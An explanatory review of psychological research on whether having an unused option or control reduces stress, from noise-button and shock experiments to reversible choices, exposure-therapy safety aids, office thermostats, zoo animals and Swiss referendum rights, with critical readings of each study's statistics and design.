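Koffman's experiment at the University of Manitoba crossed control with prediction, but details of its design weaken its conclusion. Each group had 20 students. Those who worked on problems saw 30 incomplete patterns and guessed which missing piece most people would choose. The researchers had removed the correct piece from every set, so the experimenter could call any answer right or wrong. She called half of them wrong in a fixed order, regardless of what people said.

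In the two groups meant to feel in control, a 90-decibel tone followed every "wrong" answer and no "right" ones. In the other two groups, it followed half of the "wrong" answers and half of the "right" ones. Nothing people did affected the feedback or the tone, so the control was an illusion. To vary whether people could predict the tone, the experimenter pointed to a card announcing it either just before it began or just after.

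Everyone was then given 20 anagrams that all followed the same pattern. The most sensitive measure was how many anagrams people needed before they solved three in a row within 15 seconds each. Among the four groups that had worked on the earlier patterns, control explained about 20% of the variation in this score and the warning about 7%. People who had lacked control also reported lower mood.

Koffman concluded that either control or prediction was enough to prevent helplessness, but the comparisons between groups support this only for control. People with control did not differ reliably from those who had heard no noise. People who had the warning but no control did not differ reliably from those who had just listened to the noise, the group that the noise had harmed.

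The warning card also did little to make the noise feel predictable. People who saw it before the tone rated the noise's predictability at 2.65 out of 5, against 2.50 for people who saw it afterwards. People with control rated it much higher than people without, at 3.75 against 1.75. For those with control, the word "wrong" always came before a tone, so they had a warning whether or not the experimenter used the card. The experiment therefore compared people who had both control and prediction with people who lacked control and mostly felt unable to predict the noise. It shows that control and prediction together help, but not which of them is responsible.

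People who leave the button unpressed learn nothing about when the noise will come, so a theory based purely on information gives no reason to expect the button to relieve their stress.

### Three explanations without a limit

A button could prevent learned helplessness, because people who believe they could stop the noise have no reason to conclude that nothing they do matters. This explanation doesn't depend on how bad the noise might get. If it is right, the benefit should appear mostly afterwards, when people face something new and have to decide how hard to try, as it did in the original noise experiments.

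In 1978, Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale added that the effect depends on what people blame. Someone who blames a lasting and general cause, such as being bad at everything, should give up in more situations than someone who blames bad luck. Koffman's results don't support this. People with and without control explained their performance in much the same way, and those who had only listened to the noise did badly on the anagrams even though they had no earlier performance to explain.

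Lubow, Rosenblatt and Weiner found that a light coming on immediately after each noise also protected people. They argued that noise is harmful when it has no regular connection with anything else, so any regular connection should help. But people who never press the button never experience a connection between pressing it and the noise. The argument can explain why the button would protect them only if being told about a connection works as well as experiencing one.

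The explanation based on agreement is that people who leave the button alone have chosen to stay, so they may decide that the noise can't be so bad. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people judge their own feelings partly by observing what they do, as they would judge someone else's. Vantress mentions a 1968 experiment by Bandler, Madaras and Bem in which people found shocks they could escape *more* uncomfortable than shocks they could not, although their skin conductance was the same. Bem's argument could explain this result, which otherwise seems to count against the benefits of control. People who escaped a shock may have concluded that it was bad, while people who sat through one concluded that it was bearable.

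If this is right, the button helps *because* nobody presses it, and anyone who presses it should find the noise worse than people without a button do. An experimenter could also let people agree freely to the noise and then give them no way to stop it. If agreement helps, they should do about as well as people with a button.

The remaining explanation, already raised as a weakness of the noise experiments, is that people are trying to please the experimenter. Researchers could test it against the others by varying how firmly the experimenter discourages people from pressing the button. Firmer discouragement should weaken a real benefit, because people will doubt that they can use the button and feel less that staying is their own choice. But people who are trying to please the experimenter should try even harder, because the experimenter's hopes will be more obvious.

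| Explanation | The button should help most when | It should make little difference when |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the worst outcome | People fear something much worse than they usually get | A trusted timer already sets the same limit |
| Better prediction | People press it, and so know when the noise will end | Nobody presses it |
| Protection from helplessness | People face a new task after long exposure | They are waiting for the first burst |
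| Agreement to bear the noise | People stay with little pressure from the experimenter | They have already agreed freely to the noise |
| Pleasing the experimenter | The experimenter's hopes are obvious | The measure is one that people can't easily adjust, such as skin conductance |

### Holding prediction constant

*Effects of actual and potential stressor control* (Carr and Wilde, 1988) is the most direct test of the minimax explanation against the prediction explanation. This journal article reports Carr's two experiments with bursts of noise, one on control that people used and one on control that they left unused. People with and without control had the same information about when the noise would come. They were also alike in age, sex, coping style, desire for control, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress).

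People with control showed less bodily stress as they waited for the noise. Carr and Wilde concluded that this supports minimax and contradicts theories that attribute the benefit to prediction. Their conclusion about prediction is convincing because the groups had the same information and differed only in control. Their study is also better evidence about unused control than the Manitoba experiment or the studies with shocks and photographs, because people in those studies used their control.

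The timing of the difference also fits the minimax explanation. A limit on the worst outcome should matter most while that outcome is still possible, which is when the difference appeared. If control worked by protecting against helplessness, the difference would more likely appear afterwards, on a new task.

However, the results don't support everything Miller proposed. Her second premise implies that if people were more relaxed before a burst, the burst itself should have troubled them less. Carr found no reliable difference during the burst, and in 1985 he described minimax as only "partially supported", a qualification that the 1988 summary leaves out.

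Only one kind of measure showed an effect, but it was the same kind in both experiments, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Both experiments measured bodily and reported stress, before and during the noise, so a difference could have appeared by chance in four places. If each had a one-in-twenty chance, the same one would turn up in both experiments only about once in a hundred attempts. A coincidence is more likely if the researchers recorded several bodily reactions and counted a difference in any of them.

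The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that people were just being helpful, because Carr found the difference in their physical responses and not in their ratings, which are much easier to adjust. It fits poorly with Bem's theory too, since people who decide that a noise is bearable should rate it as bearable.

Even with prediction ruled out, explanations other than minimax remain. People may have relaxed because they felt that staying was their own choice, or because feeling capable is calming in itself. Neither experiment tested a guaranteed limit without control, such as the timer described above, so the results can't show that the limit was what helped.

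### Belief in control and mood

Two recent studies are much larger than most of the older ones. Because people in both used their control, we can learn from the studies what believing in control does, but not what happens when control goes unused.

The experiment by Meier and colleagues had 168 participants, including 38 who did a similar task without shocks or noise. Among the other 130, the drop in mood was related more to how much control people believed they had than to whether their keys worked. People whose sense of control stayed low became more depressed in mood than those whose sense of control was moderate, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the keys had worked. The three patterns of belief accounted for about 9% of the variation in mood change and about 22% of the variation in helplessness.

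Anxiety did not vary with beliefs about control. This fits protection from helplessness better than minimax, because a limit on what is coming ought to relieve anxiety above all. But the keys provided little limit. A correct press spared people four seconds of stimulation, and only after they had endured six to eight. The shocks started again a few seconds later, so even someone who pressed perfectly still had good reason to be anxious.

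Mood may also affect belief in control. The researchers randomly assigned who got working keys, but they could not randomly assign who would feel in control, and people whose mood is sinking may come to feel that nothing they do works. To strengthen people's confidence directly, the researchers falsely told half of those with dummy keys, before the shocks, that they were among the best 10% at coping with difficulties, then had them recall three situations they had handled well. Their confidence in their ability to cope rose no more than other people's, so the experiment can't show whether greater confidence would have protected them.

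The researchers registered the study in March 2025, more than five years after they finished collecting the data, so the registration does little to rule out that they chose their analysis after seeing the results. They call for a larger sample to confirm the three patterns.

### Stopping a wheel before a speech

*Sense of control buffers against stress*, the *eLife* study from February 2026, tested whether control over one thing protects people from stress about another. In its second experiment, 201 people played an easy version of the game in which they had to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. Another 94 watched videos they found pleasant and calming. Everyone then learned they would have to do another task. For some it was a harmless exercise about a recipe. For others it was the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing stress by having people perform in front of others.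 After a while the researchers told them they would not have to do it.

The prospect of the task raised people's stress ratings by 12.8 points after the wheel game and by 20.6 points after the videos. When people heard that they wouldn't have to do it, their ratings fell by 20.0 points in the wheel group and 13.9 in the video group. The difference between the groups in the size of the rise held up in the researchers' further analyses, but the difference in the size of the fall was no longer significant in one of them.

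If control was what helped, minimax can't easily explain why, because being good at stopping a wheel doesn't limit how badly a speech might go. Participants also hadn't agreed to endure the speech in exchange for playing the game. The result looks more like learned helplessness in reverse, where people who have just seen their actions work expect to cope with whatever comes next. Similarly, animals cope better with a later stressor if they could control an earlier one.

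Something other than control may have helped. The comparison group watched videos instead of playing a wheel game they couldn't control, so the groups also differed in how active they were and how often they had just succeeded at something. A run of small successes may put people in a good mood, which could make the prospect of a speech less alarming. The study's evidence against this is that the link between control and stress during the game remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people won. When they adjusted only for difficulty, ten more points of control went with 1.3 fewer points of stress in the first experiment and 3.3 fewer in the second. This relationship is modest and, like the beliefs in the experiment by Meier and colleagues, didn't come from random assignment.

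All the measures of stress were ratings, so people may again have been giving the ratings they thought were wanted, though this is less likely than in the noise experiments. They took part online, with no experimenter in the room, and it would not have been obvious to someone playing with a wheel that it was meant to make a speech less frightening.

If the benefit comes from seeing one's actions work, an unused button probably could not provide it. Someone who has never pressed the button beside their chair has only the experimenter's word that it works, whereas someone who has stopped a wheel dozens of times has good evidence that they can control it. The person with the unused button may stay calm only as long as they believe the experimenter.

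## When does an unused option fail or do harm?

A person may believe the experimenter about the button and still get no comfort from it because they doubt they could use it. Pressing a button takes no skill, but other ways out require strength, quick reactions or the nerve to interrupt someone.

*Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out an action successfully. Litt (1988), in *Self-Efficacy and Perceived Control*, studied it with the cold pressor test, in which people keep a hand in painfully cold water for as long as they can. When people's self-efficacy changed, so did the time they could stand the water. In a second experiment, self-efficacy and control were separable, and people did best when both were high. Litt concluded that control is most helpful to the people who are most confident they can use it.

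*The influence of perceived control and self-efficacy on the sensory evaluation of experimentally induced pain* (2011) reached a similar conclusion. People with more self-efficacy expected less pain, and this expectation accounted for the link between self-efficacy and the pain they later felt. Neither study was specifically about unused control, but doubt should matter there too. Suppose someone would press a button if their discomfort reached 6 out of 10, but thinks there is an even chance they would freeze and have to endure a 10. In a bad session they can expect an 8 on average, and the worst case is still 10.

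Embarrassment may be a more common obstacle than lack of skill. It may be one reason the right to leave gave people in Klein and colleagues' experiment no sense of control over the noise. Telling people they are good at coping may not help much either, since it made no clear difference to confidence in Meier and colleagues' experiment.

### Control as a burden

Some people would rather not have a control even when they are confident they could use it. In a 1989 review, *Negative Reactions to Increases in Perceived Personal Control*, the psychologist Jerry Burger argued that more control can make people feel worse when it makes them worry about how they look to others, when it makes a good outcome less likely (for instance, because someone else would decide better), or when it makes something unpleasant more predictable and so keeps their attention on it.

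A button that stops the noise could easily cause the kind of worry Burger describes. Someone who presses it may look weak, and someone who endures the noise instead is partly to blame for their own discomfort. Patients with a pain pump who feared giving themselves too much of the drug had a similar worry.

An unused option should burden people less than a control they have to operate. A patient can leave decisions to the nurse and keep a button for emergencies. But they still have to judge what counts as an emergency, and may blame themselves later if they judge badly.

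### Choices that stay open

People like to be able to change their minds, and many will pay more at a shop that accepts returns. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, argue that this freedom can make them less happy with what they end up with. When people are stuck with something, they tend to find reasons to like it. If they can still exchange it, they keep looking for faults.

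To test this, the two psychologists ran a photography course at Harvard. Each student took 12 photographs that meant something to them, learned to make large prints of two, and had to give one away. The experimenter told some students that their choice was final. The others could swap the prints over the next few days, and the experimenter promised to phone them before posting the rejected print to England.

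The students rated how much they preferred one print to the other before they chose, and again about three days later. Preference for the kept print grew more among students whose choice was final than among those who could still swap (p = 0.03). Gilbert and Ebert excluded the only student who swapped, so the analysis compares 13 students who could not change their choice with 12 who could but never did. Excluding her probably weakened the result, because someone who swaps a print presumably doesn't much like it.

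The option to swap did harm without students noticing. Those who could swap were about as content with that arrangement as the others were with theirs, and reported thinking about the prints about as much. At the last measurement, several days after the chance to swap had ended, the gap between the groups remained but was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

Students who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. To address this, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students learned whether they could change their choice only after making it. Students ranked nine art posters, then chose either their third- or fourth-ranked poster to take home. Some then learned that they could exchange it at any time in the next month, and others that they could not.

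Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students whose choice was final ranked their poster an average of 0.7 places higher than before, while the 15 who could exchange theirs hardly changed its ranking (p = 0.05 for the difference). However, 12 of these 29 students had picked the poster they had ranked lower, so the rankings may not have been a good measure of what they wanted.

The students who could exchange their posters fared worse, but most people would choose to be in that group. When Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would prefer it, and 84% thought the average student would. People asked to predict their feelings in the two experiments did not expect the option to exchange to make any difference. Asking people whether they want such an option is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will make them more satisfied.

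Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam have since studied why open choices might have this effect. According to *Keeping one's options open* (2011), thoughts about a decision come to mind more easily while people can still change it. People might not notice this, which would explain why the photography students did not report thinking about their prints more. In three studies reported in *Reversible decisions* (2013), people who had made a final choice more easily thought of the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected. The opposite tended to be true when people could still change their choice.

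A review from the same university, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), says earlier research has "unequivocally" shown that reversible choices lead to less satisfaction and more regret. The original experiments don't support so strong a claim. The groups in the photography study were so small that only a difference of more than about 0.8 standard deviations would have been significant, and both main results only just reached significance.

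The Amsterdam explanation also relies partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a large, failed attempt by many laboratories to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments. That experiment tested people who argued against their own views, not reversible choices, so the photography result may still be right. A similarly large replication for reversible choices would be useful.

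If the result holds, it counts against one explanation of the noise button's effect, that people who don't press it have agreed to the noise and so mind it less. By the same reasoning, students who could have swapped their print but didn't had chosen it twice, and should have liked it more than students who couldn't swap.

Other differences between the button and the swap may also explain why one seems to help and the other to harm. The noise ends within half an hour, and people don't need to come to like it. They can forget about the button unless things get bad. The offer to swap encourages people to keep comparing the print they will own for years with the one they will give up. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to reverse a decision may be well worth it when there is a real chance of a dreadful mistake. An unused option seems most likely to do harm when it stops people from settling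 on a choice they would otherwise accept, and when neither outcome would be a disaster.

### Rules that might still change

People may also find it harder to accept a rule they might escape. In an experiment in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some then read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would do so if most officials voted for the change, which was likely.

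Students who thought the change was certain were more favourable to lower limits than students who had read only about the experts (p = 0.04). Those who thought it was merely likely were less favourable, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Both reactions came from students who drove often. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction, since they had no reason to accept or resist the new limits.

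A possible objection is that a settled law sounds more sensible than a disputed one. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. If people were just judging how sensible the law was, the country should not have mattered.

When the ban was certain, people who would be subject to it rated using a phone while driving as less important to them than people who read about India did. When the ban might still fail, they rated phone use as more important. Whether the chance of failure was quite small or reasonable made no detectable difference.

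Some of the reported p-values in this second experiment look too small, apparently because the researchers tested differences between two groups with a calculation meant for four. If their other figures are right, the p-value for resistance to a very likely ban, compared with no ban, should be about 0.10 instead of 0.04. For acceptance of a certain ban, it should be about 0.06 instead of 0.02. The overall pattern, in which people's reactions depended on both the country and the certainty of the ban, is still clearly significant.

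Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that fighting a rule nobody can change wastes effort, so people are better off giving up. If they have a chance of beating a rule, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to try.

In the experiments, the possible way out was a vote by officials, which participants could not control. Someone who can end a restriction whenever they like has less reason to resist it than someone who can only hope that others will end it. Participants also gave their opinions minutes after reading about a law they had never lived under. The experiments therefore don't show that a way out makes every restriction harder to bear.

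Attention seems to matter too. In Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), *Response to restrictive policies*, people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Reminding people of an unused way out might therefore remind them of what they want to escape. But people who forget the way out can't take comfort from it, as may have happened with the working dial for carbon dioxide.

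Resistance isn't always bad, either. Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens make excuses for a regime that seems permanent, and become angry when they see similar regimes fall. This anger may be unpleasant, but it would be strange to count their earlier excuses as a benefit of having no way out. The researchers also doubt that people would accept every rule just because it was final, and give the example of a state that suddenly decided to arrange all marriages.

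### Feeling safe now and recovering later

The caffeine experiment did not show whether carrying a remedy helps people with panic disorder over the following months. Carrying one could even slow their recovery. In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear until they learn that it is less dangerous than they thought. A claustrophobic patient who sits in a small room with a tranquilliser in their pocket may feel calmer but conclude that they coped only because they had the pill.

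Mark Powers, Jasper Smits and Michael Telch tested this in 2004 with people who feared enclosed spaces. Everyone who received exposure therapy practised staying in a small chamber. Some had no safety aids, some were free to use aids that made the chamber feel safer, and some were told to use them. Fear fell less among people who were free to use the aids than among those who had none, and having the aids available weakened the therapy about as much as using them.

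This is some of the most direct evidence that an unused option can do harm, but other studies have not always found the same thing. Jennifer Sy and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011, also with people who feared enclosed spaces, and found no significant difference in how much their fear fell. In an earlier study of agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave, Stanley Rachman and colleagues found that patients who could leave when their fear became too strong improved about as much as patients who had to stay.

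Rachman later argued that safety aids can be useful early in treatment if patients use them sparingly, partly because frightened people may otherwise refuse treatment or drop out. A trial that includes only people who have agreed to treatment can't detect this benefit. An unused way out could therefore slow learning for each patient who stays but still help more patients overcome their fear.

The harm probably depends on what patients conclude from having the aid available. If they never touched it and nothing bad happened, they have good evidence that the room is safe but none about how they would cope without the aid, which may be what really worries them. A therapist could remove the aid before treatment ends so that patients also learn that they can manage without it.

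### What people can learn from a button they never press

Patients who never use a safety aid at least learn something about the room. They learn nothing about whether the aid would have worked, and the same is true of the noise button. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × p(evidence | button works) / p(evidence | button is a dummy).

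Suppose a person thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the button works, and sits through a session of noise without pressing it. The noise would have continued whether or not the button worked, so the session gives no evidence about the button. The odds remain 9 to 1, even after a thousand such sessions. People may feel more confident in the button after a long history without trouble, even though they have no more reason to think it works.

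The request not to press may even be a reason for doubt. An experimenter whose button is a dummy has more need to keep people from trying it. If 90% of experimenters with dummies make the request, but only 60% of those with working buttons do, hearing it should lower the odds from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 6 to 1.

These percentages are invented, but the suspicion would have been correct in the caffeine experiment.

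Trying the button is much more informative, although even a dummy will sometimes seem to work. The bursts in Klein and colleagues' experiment lasted nine seconds on average, so a press at a random moment during a burst has about a one-in-nine chance of coming within a second of its natural end. If a working button always stops the noise within a second, one successful press should raise the odds that the button works from 9:1 to 81:1, and a second success in another burst should raise them to 729:1. Coincidences like this may help explain why many people with dummy keys in Meier and colleagues' experiment kept believing the keys worked.

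A demonstration shows only that the button worked at the time. Someone could disconnect it afterwards, or it could fail when more is at stake. The best demonstrations are therefore recent, happen at times the person chooses, and take place under conditions like those in which they would need the button.

People can also rely on what others tell them about a button, but only if those others would say something different about a dummy button. A previous participant's report that pressing the button stopped the noise is good evidence that it works, but an experimenter's description is no evidence if the experimenter would describe a dummy the same way.

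The fact that nobody has complained may count as evidence too. Suppose 200 people have had the button, each had a 1% chance of pressing it, and anyone who found that it was a dummy would have complained publicly. The chance that none of the 200 pressed it is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The chance of hearing no complaints is only 13% if the button is a dummy, but 100% if it works. Someone who began with even odds should therefore be about 88% confident that the button works after hearing no complaints. But if the experimenter's request would have kept everyone from pressing the button, there would be no complaints either way, and their confidence should stay at 50%.

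### When people learn that the control was fake

No published experiment appears to have measured people's stress after they left a control unused and learned, during the stressful event, that it had never worked. When experimenters reveal that a control was a dummy, they usually do so after taking all their measurements.

The closest evidence comes from the people in Meier and colleagues' experiment who had dummy keys and never felt much in control. Nobody had told them the keys were fake, but after pressing them repeatedly, they apparently concluded that the keys did nothing.

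Losing a control that once worked also seems to be stressful, as it was for Hanson and colleagues' monkeys and for people in one of Zvolensky's experiments. But in both studies, those who never had control were also worse off than those who kept it, so the results don't show that losing control is worse than never having it.

Discovering that a control is fake may be worse than losing a real one, because people also learn that someone has deceived them. They may then distrust what that person says about other things, including real safeguards. An experimenter could test this by stopping a noise session halfway and telling one group that their button had just broken and another that theirs had never worked. A third group would keep a working button, and a fourth would never have had one. If people who learned that their button was fake were more stressed than those who had never had a button,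 anyone offering a fake control would have to weigh its comfort against the chance that people find out.

### When to expect relief

The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and the ones about fear and open decisions rest partly on inference from experiments that measured something other than stress. An unused option seems most likely to bring relief when:

- people remember that they have it and have good reason to believe that it works, ideally because they or someone they trust has tried it
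- they are confident that they could use it in time, without much embarrassment or blame
- it protects them from something they really fear
- they can leave it alone without constantly reconsidering a decision that they would otherwise have accepted
- they need to get through something unpleasant, and are not trying to learn that they would be safe without a way out

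## Do rarely used options and rights help in daily life?

People had the noise button for 25 minutes and the caffeine antidote for little more than an hour. An office worker may sit for ten years beside a window that opens, and Swiss citizens have a lifelong right to force a vote on a new law. If unused options comfort people only while they are new, the comfort should fade in these longer cases.

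To show that an unused option helps, researchers must compare people who have the option but don't use it with people who lack it but whose circumstances are otherwise the same. These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory, because people tend to use a good option, and even one they don't use may change how others treat them. The well-known nursing-home studies don't help here, because residents used the control that staff gave them. The case that comes closest to meeting the conditions involved only four giant pandas, which stayed where they were when a door was open.

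### Thermostats and desk fans

In 1990 the building researcher Monica Paciuk distinguished three levels of control over room temperature. *Available control* is what the building offers, such as a window that opens or an adjustable thermostat. *Exercised control* is how often people use these options. *Perceived control* is how much control people feel they have, which Paciuk thought depended on the other two.

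Potential control is control that people have, and believe they have, but don't use. However, an office worker may leave a thermostat alone because the room is already comfortable, because a colleague may object to any change, or because the worker suspects that the thermostat does nothing. Al Atrash and colleagues (2022) therefore separate the questions of which controls an office has, whether workers think they exist, whether they want them, how often they use them, and why they leave some of them alone.

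Workers who leave the thermostat alone because the room is comfortable have no discomfort to relieve, whereas people who leave the noise button alone still hear the noise. The most useful offices to study would be uncomfortable ones where workers could change the temperature but don't. In those offices, however, something usually stops them, such as a colleague who objects, so they may not feel that they have control at all.

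*Perceived control over indoor climate* surveyed 236 people in nine modern Dutch office buildings. They rated their control at only 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (full). Those who felt they had a lot of control were considerably more satisfied with their indoor environment. But as with the aircraft-noise survey, being satisfied could also make people feel more in control, and those who felt in control were probably using it.

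Boerstra and colleagues (2015), in *Comfort and performance impact of personal control over thermal environment in summer*, compared the same airflow with and without personal control. They invited 23 people to two sessions of about two and a half hours each. In the first, people could adjust a desk fan to any speed at any time, and the researchers recorded the airflow. In the second, the fans were still on the desks, but the researchers ran them from the next room and gave each person exactly the airflow they had chosen in the first session.

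Each person served as their own partner in this yoked design, so nobody had to put up with airflow that suited someone else. People felt much more in control in the first session, as the researchers expected. But they were no more comfortable, and they reported equally intense headaches, tiredness and other symptoms that being in a particular building can cause.

If anything, the design should have favoured control, because someone who felt cooler on the second day than on the first would have received too much air and been unable to turn it down. The researchers still found no difference in comfort, which suggests that any benefit of feeling in control was small.

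The main weakness is that the session with control always came first, because the researchers had to record the airflow before they could replay it. People may have been more at ease in the second session because they knew the room and the tests, which could have hidden a benefit of control. The order would also distort the comparison of test performance, because people usually do better on a test they have taken before. The study also had only 23 people, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was at least 0.6 times the standard deviation of people's changes between sessions.

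People in the first session could adjust the fan throughout, so this is evidence about control that people used. It is still relevant to unused control, because if having a dial and turning it does not make people more comfortable, it is hard to see why having one and leaving it alone would. Control may not have helped because a slightly warm room on a summer day is not frightening. If Miller is right that control helps by limiting the worst that can happen, control over a desk fan should help very little, since the worst that can happen is mild discomfort.

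Offices could provide a better test. In an automated building with a manual temperature override that occupants don't know about, managers could tell the people on a randomly chosen half of the floors about it, then log each use and the temperature on every floor. If people rarely used the override and temperatures stayed the same, any difference in satisfaction after a year would have to come from knowing it was available. The test would work best in a building that people find uncomfortable, though they would also be most likely to use the override there.

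### Pandas beside an open door

Zoo keepers usually decide where an animal spends its day, so they can easily test what changes when they give it a choice. Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005), in *Enclosure choice and well being in giant pandas*, compared the same four pandas when keepers confined each one to its exhibit and when it could move freely between the exhibit and a bedroom that visitors couldn't see.

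With the door open, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less cortisol in their urine. They were active for about the same amount of time whether it was open or closed. According to the British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, the pandas benefited even when they chose to stay outside.

This resembles the noise button in several ways. The exhibit was the same whether the door was open or closed, and when it was open, a panda that stayed inside had a way out that it wasn't using. Nobody had asked the pandas not to use the door, and they were very unlikely to be trying to please the researchers.

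But the pandas did use the bedroom some of the time, and this makes the comparison harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a confined panda is agitated in 30 out of every 100 observations. Now the keepers open the door, and the panda goes inside on half of the occasions when it is agitated. The researchers then see it outside 85 times, and it is agitated in 15 of them, which is

15 / 85 ≈ 18%.

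Agitation in the exhibit has fallen from 30% to 18%, but only because the panda now spends some of its agitated moments out of sight. It is agitated as often as before. Looking only at animals that stay in the exhibit therefore does not isolate the effect of an unused door, because the animals that most need the door are the ones that go through it.

The cortisol result avoids this problem because urinary cortisol reflects the hours before collection, wherever the panda spent them. But that means it also includes any benefit of resting in the bedroom. Behaviour could have improved because upset pandas left, and cortisol could have fallen because they rested, so neither measure on its own shows that a door helps an animal that never uses it.

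A panda, like the dogs in the early shock experiments, can learn what its option does only by trying it. So an animal must have tried even a rarely used option at least once.

*Issues of choice and control in the behaviour* (2006) describes a similar change in two sibling polar bears. When they could enter their indoor dens, they played together more and spent less time on *stereotyped behaviour*, which is repetitive movement with no obvious purpose, such as pacing. Two siblings in one enclosure are close to a single case, because if one stops pacing and starts a game, the other's behaviour changes too.

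Kurtycz, who studied apes at Lincoln Park Zoo, tested outdoor access more fairly. She compared days when chimpanzees and gorillas had to stay indoors with times when they could go out but remained inside. Case Western Reserve University describes the 2014 study as one of a growing number to show that choice benefits captive animals.

The results are ambiguous. Chimpanzees that could go outside but stayed indoors socialised more (p = 0.006) and were inactive less often (p = 0.03), while gorillas were inactive more often. If less inactivity means the chimpanzees were livelier and more inactivity means the gorillas were more relaxed, almost any change would count as an improvement. The chimpanzees also touched, scratched or groomed themselves more (p = 0.01), which researchers often take as a sign of anxiety in primates.

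Opening the door also changed conditions indoors. If some of the group went out, those that stayed had more room and fewer rivals, and they may have been able to hear and smell the outdoors. Judging by the reported statistics, the study included only about six chimpanzees and nine gorillas. Because members of a group affect one another, they provide less information than the same number of animals living separately.

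Captive apes concentrate their time in a small part of their enclosures. In one detailed record of where they went, chimpanzees spent half their time in 3.2% of the space they could reach, and gorillas spent half of theirs in 1.5%. Access to the outdoors did not make them any less selective indoors. A keeper who judged the value of space by how much time the apes spent in it might take nearly all of it away. But the record doesn't show whether the apes would be content without the rest of the space, or whether having it comforts them.

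Zoos could separate the value of having a door from the value of using it by observing animals during long periods when the door is unlocked but none of them go through it. Keepers would have to choose these periods in advance, such as the hour after feeding, when animals rarely leave. If the pandas were calmer during that hour on days when the door was unlocked than on days when it was locked, and had not used the bedroom earlier in the day, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything other than the unlocked door.

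### Permission that people never use

Some places allow terminally ill people to obtain legal permission for an assisted death. In Oregon, where such a law has been in force since 1997, the state health authority's annual reports show that about a third of the people who completed the legal process did not have an assisted death. Some died of their illness first. Patients and families in several countries, including patients who never used the option, have described relief at having it.

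This relief fits the idea that a limit on future suffering is calming, and the fear involved is far more serious than any that researchers could cause in a laboratory. But without a control group, the patients' accounts are evidence only of how some people felt, not of how they would have felt with equally good care and no permission. People who seek this permission probably care more about control than other patients do, and the long conversations with doctors during the process may themselves be comforting. Most of these patients in Oregon also receive hospice care, which treats pain and distress directly.

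### Swiss citizens and the right to force a vote

Rights that belong to a whole population are even harder to study, because there is seldom a similar population without them. Switzerland is unusually helpful because each of its 26 cantons, or states, has its own rules on direct democracy. Citizens who collect enough signatures can propose a change to the canton's laws or constitution (an initiative), or force a vote on a new law or new spending (an optional referendum). Some cantons make this much harder than others by requiring more signatures in less time.

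An optional referendum works like a collective veto for citizens. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) asked whether people are happier in cantons where such rights are easier to use. They built an index from 1 to 6 based on the number of signatures required, the time allowed for collecting them and the spending level at which a referendum can be called. They then compared the index with the life satisfaction ratings that more than 6,000 residents gave in 1992. The average rating was 8.2 out of 10.

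People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied, even after Frey and Stutzer adjusted for income, unemployment, education, age and family situation. The survey covered 6,000 people but only 26 sets of rights, so the result is less certain than the sample size might suggest. The *t*-value, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, was 5.1 when they treated everyone as independent. It fell to 3.1 when they took into account that people in the same canton have much in common, which was still above the 2.9 they calculated was needed for significance at the 1% level.

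Frey and Stutzer gave two reasons why direct democracy might make people happier. Politicians whom citizens can overrule may pass laws that citizens like better, and citizens may value taking part in decisions whatever the outcome. To separate the two, they compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same laws and pay the same taxes, but few of whom can vote. If citizens gain more from direct democracy than foreigners do, the extra benefit should come from being able to take part.

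Both reasons could hold even if having a right they never use doesn't make people feel better. Citizens who value taking part are using their rights, and citizens who like the laws better may never think about the rights that led to them.

#### Rights or language?

Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, tested the link again with another survey, the Swiss Household Panel, and paid more attention to culture, especially language and religion. Once they adjusted for language, they found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction.

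The cantons with the strongest rights are mostly German-speaking. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the index of rights and the share of German speakers in a canton. People in the German-speaking part of the country are also more satisfied with their lives. A researcher who ignores language may therefore attribute a difference in satisfaction to referendums when it has another cause, such as how German speakers tend to answer questions about happiness.

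This does not show that the rights have no effect. When two possible causes nearly always occur together, it is hard to tell which one matters. In a simple regression that includes both, a correlation of 0.82 increases the margin of error by a factor of

1 / √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 1.75.

This alone would lower a *t*-value of 3.1 to about 1.8, which is no longer significant, even if the estimated effect stayed the same size. With only 26 cantons, there may not be enough French-speaking places with strong rights, or German-speaking places with weak ones, to settle the question. The fairest conclusion is that the original evidence doesn't show that referendum rights make people happier, though a modest benefit remains possible.

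#### Having a right and using it

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also measured the rights separately from how often people use them. The correlation between the two was only 0.29. Between 1990 and 2005, Zurich, Basel City and Geneva had the most initiatives, although the rules are more favourable in other cantons, such as Aargau and Nidwalden.

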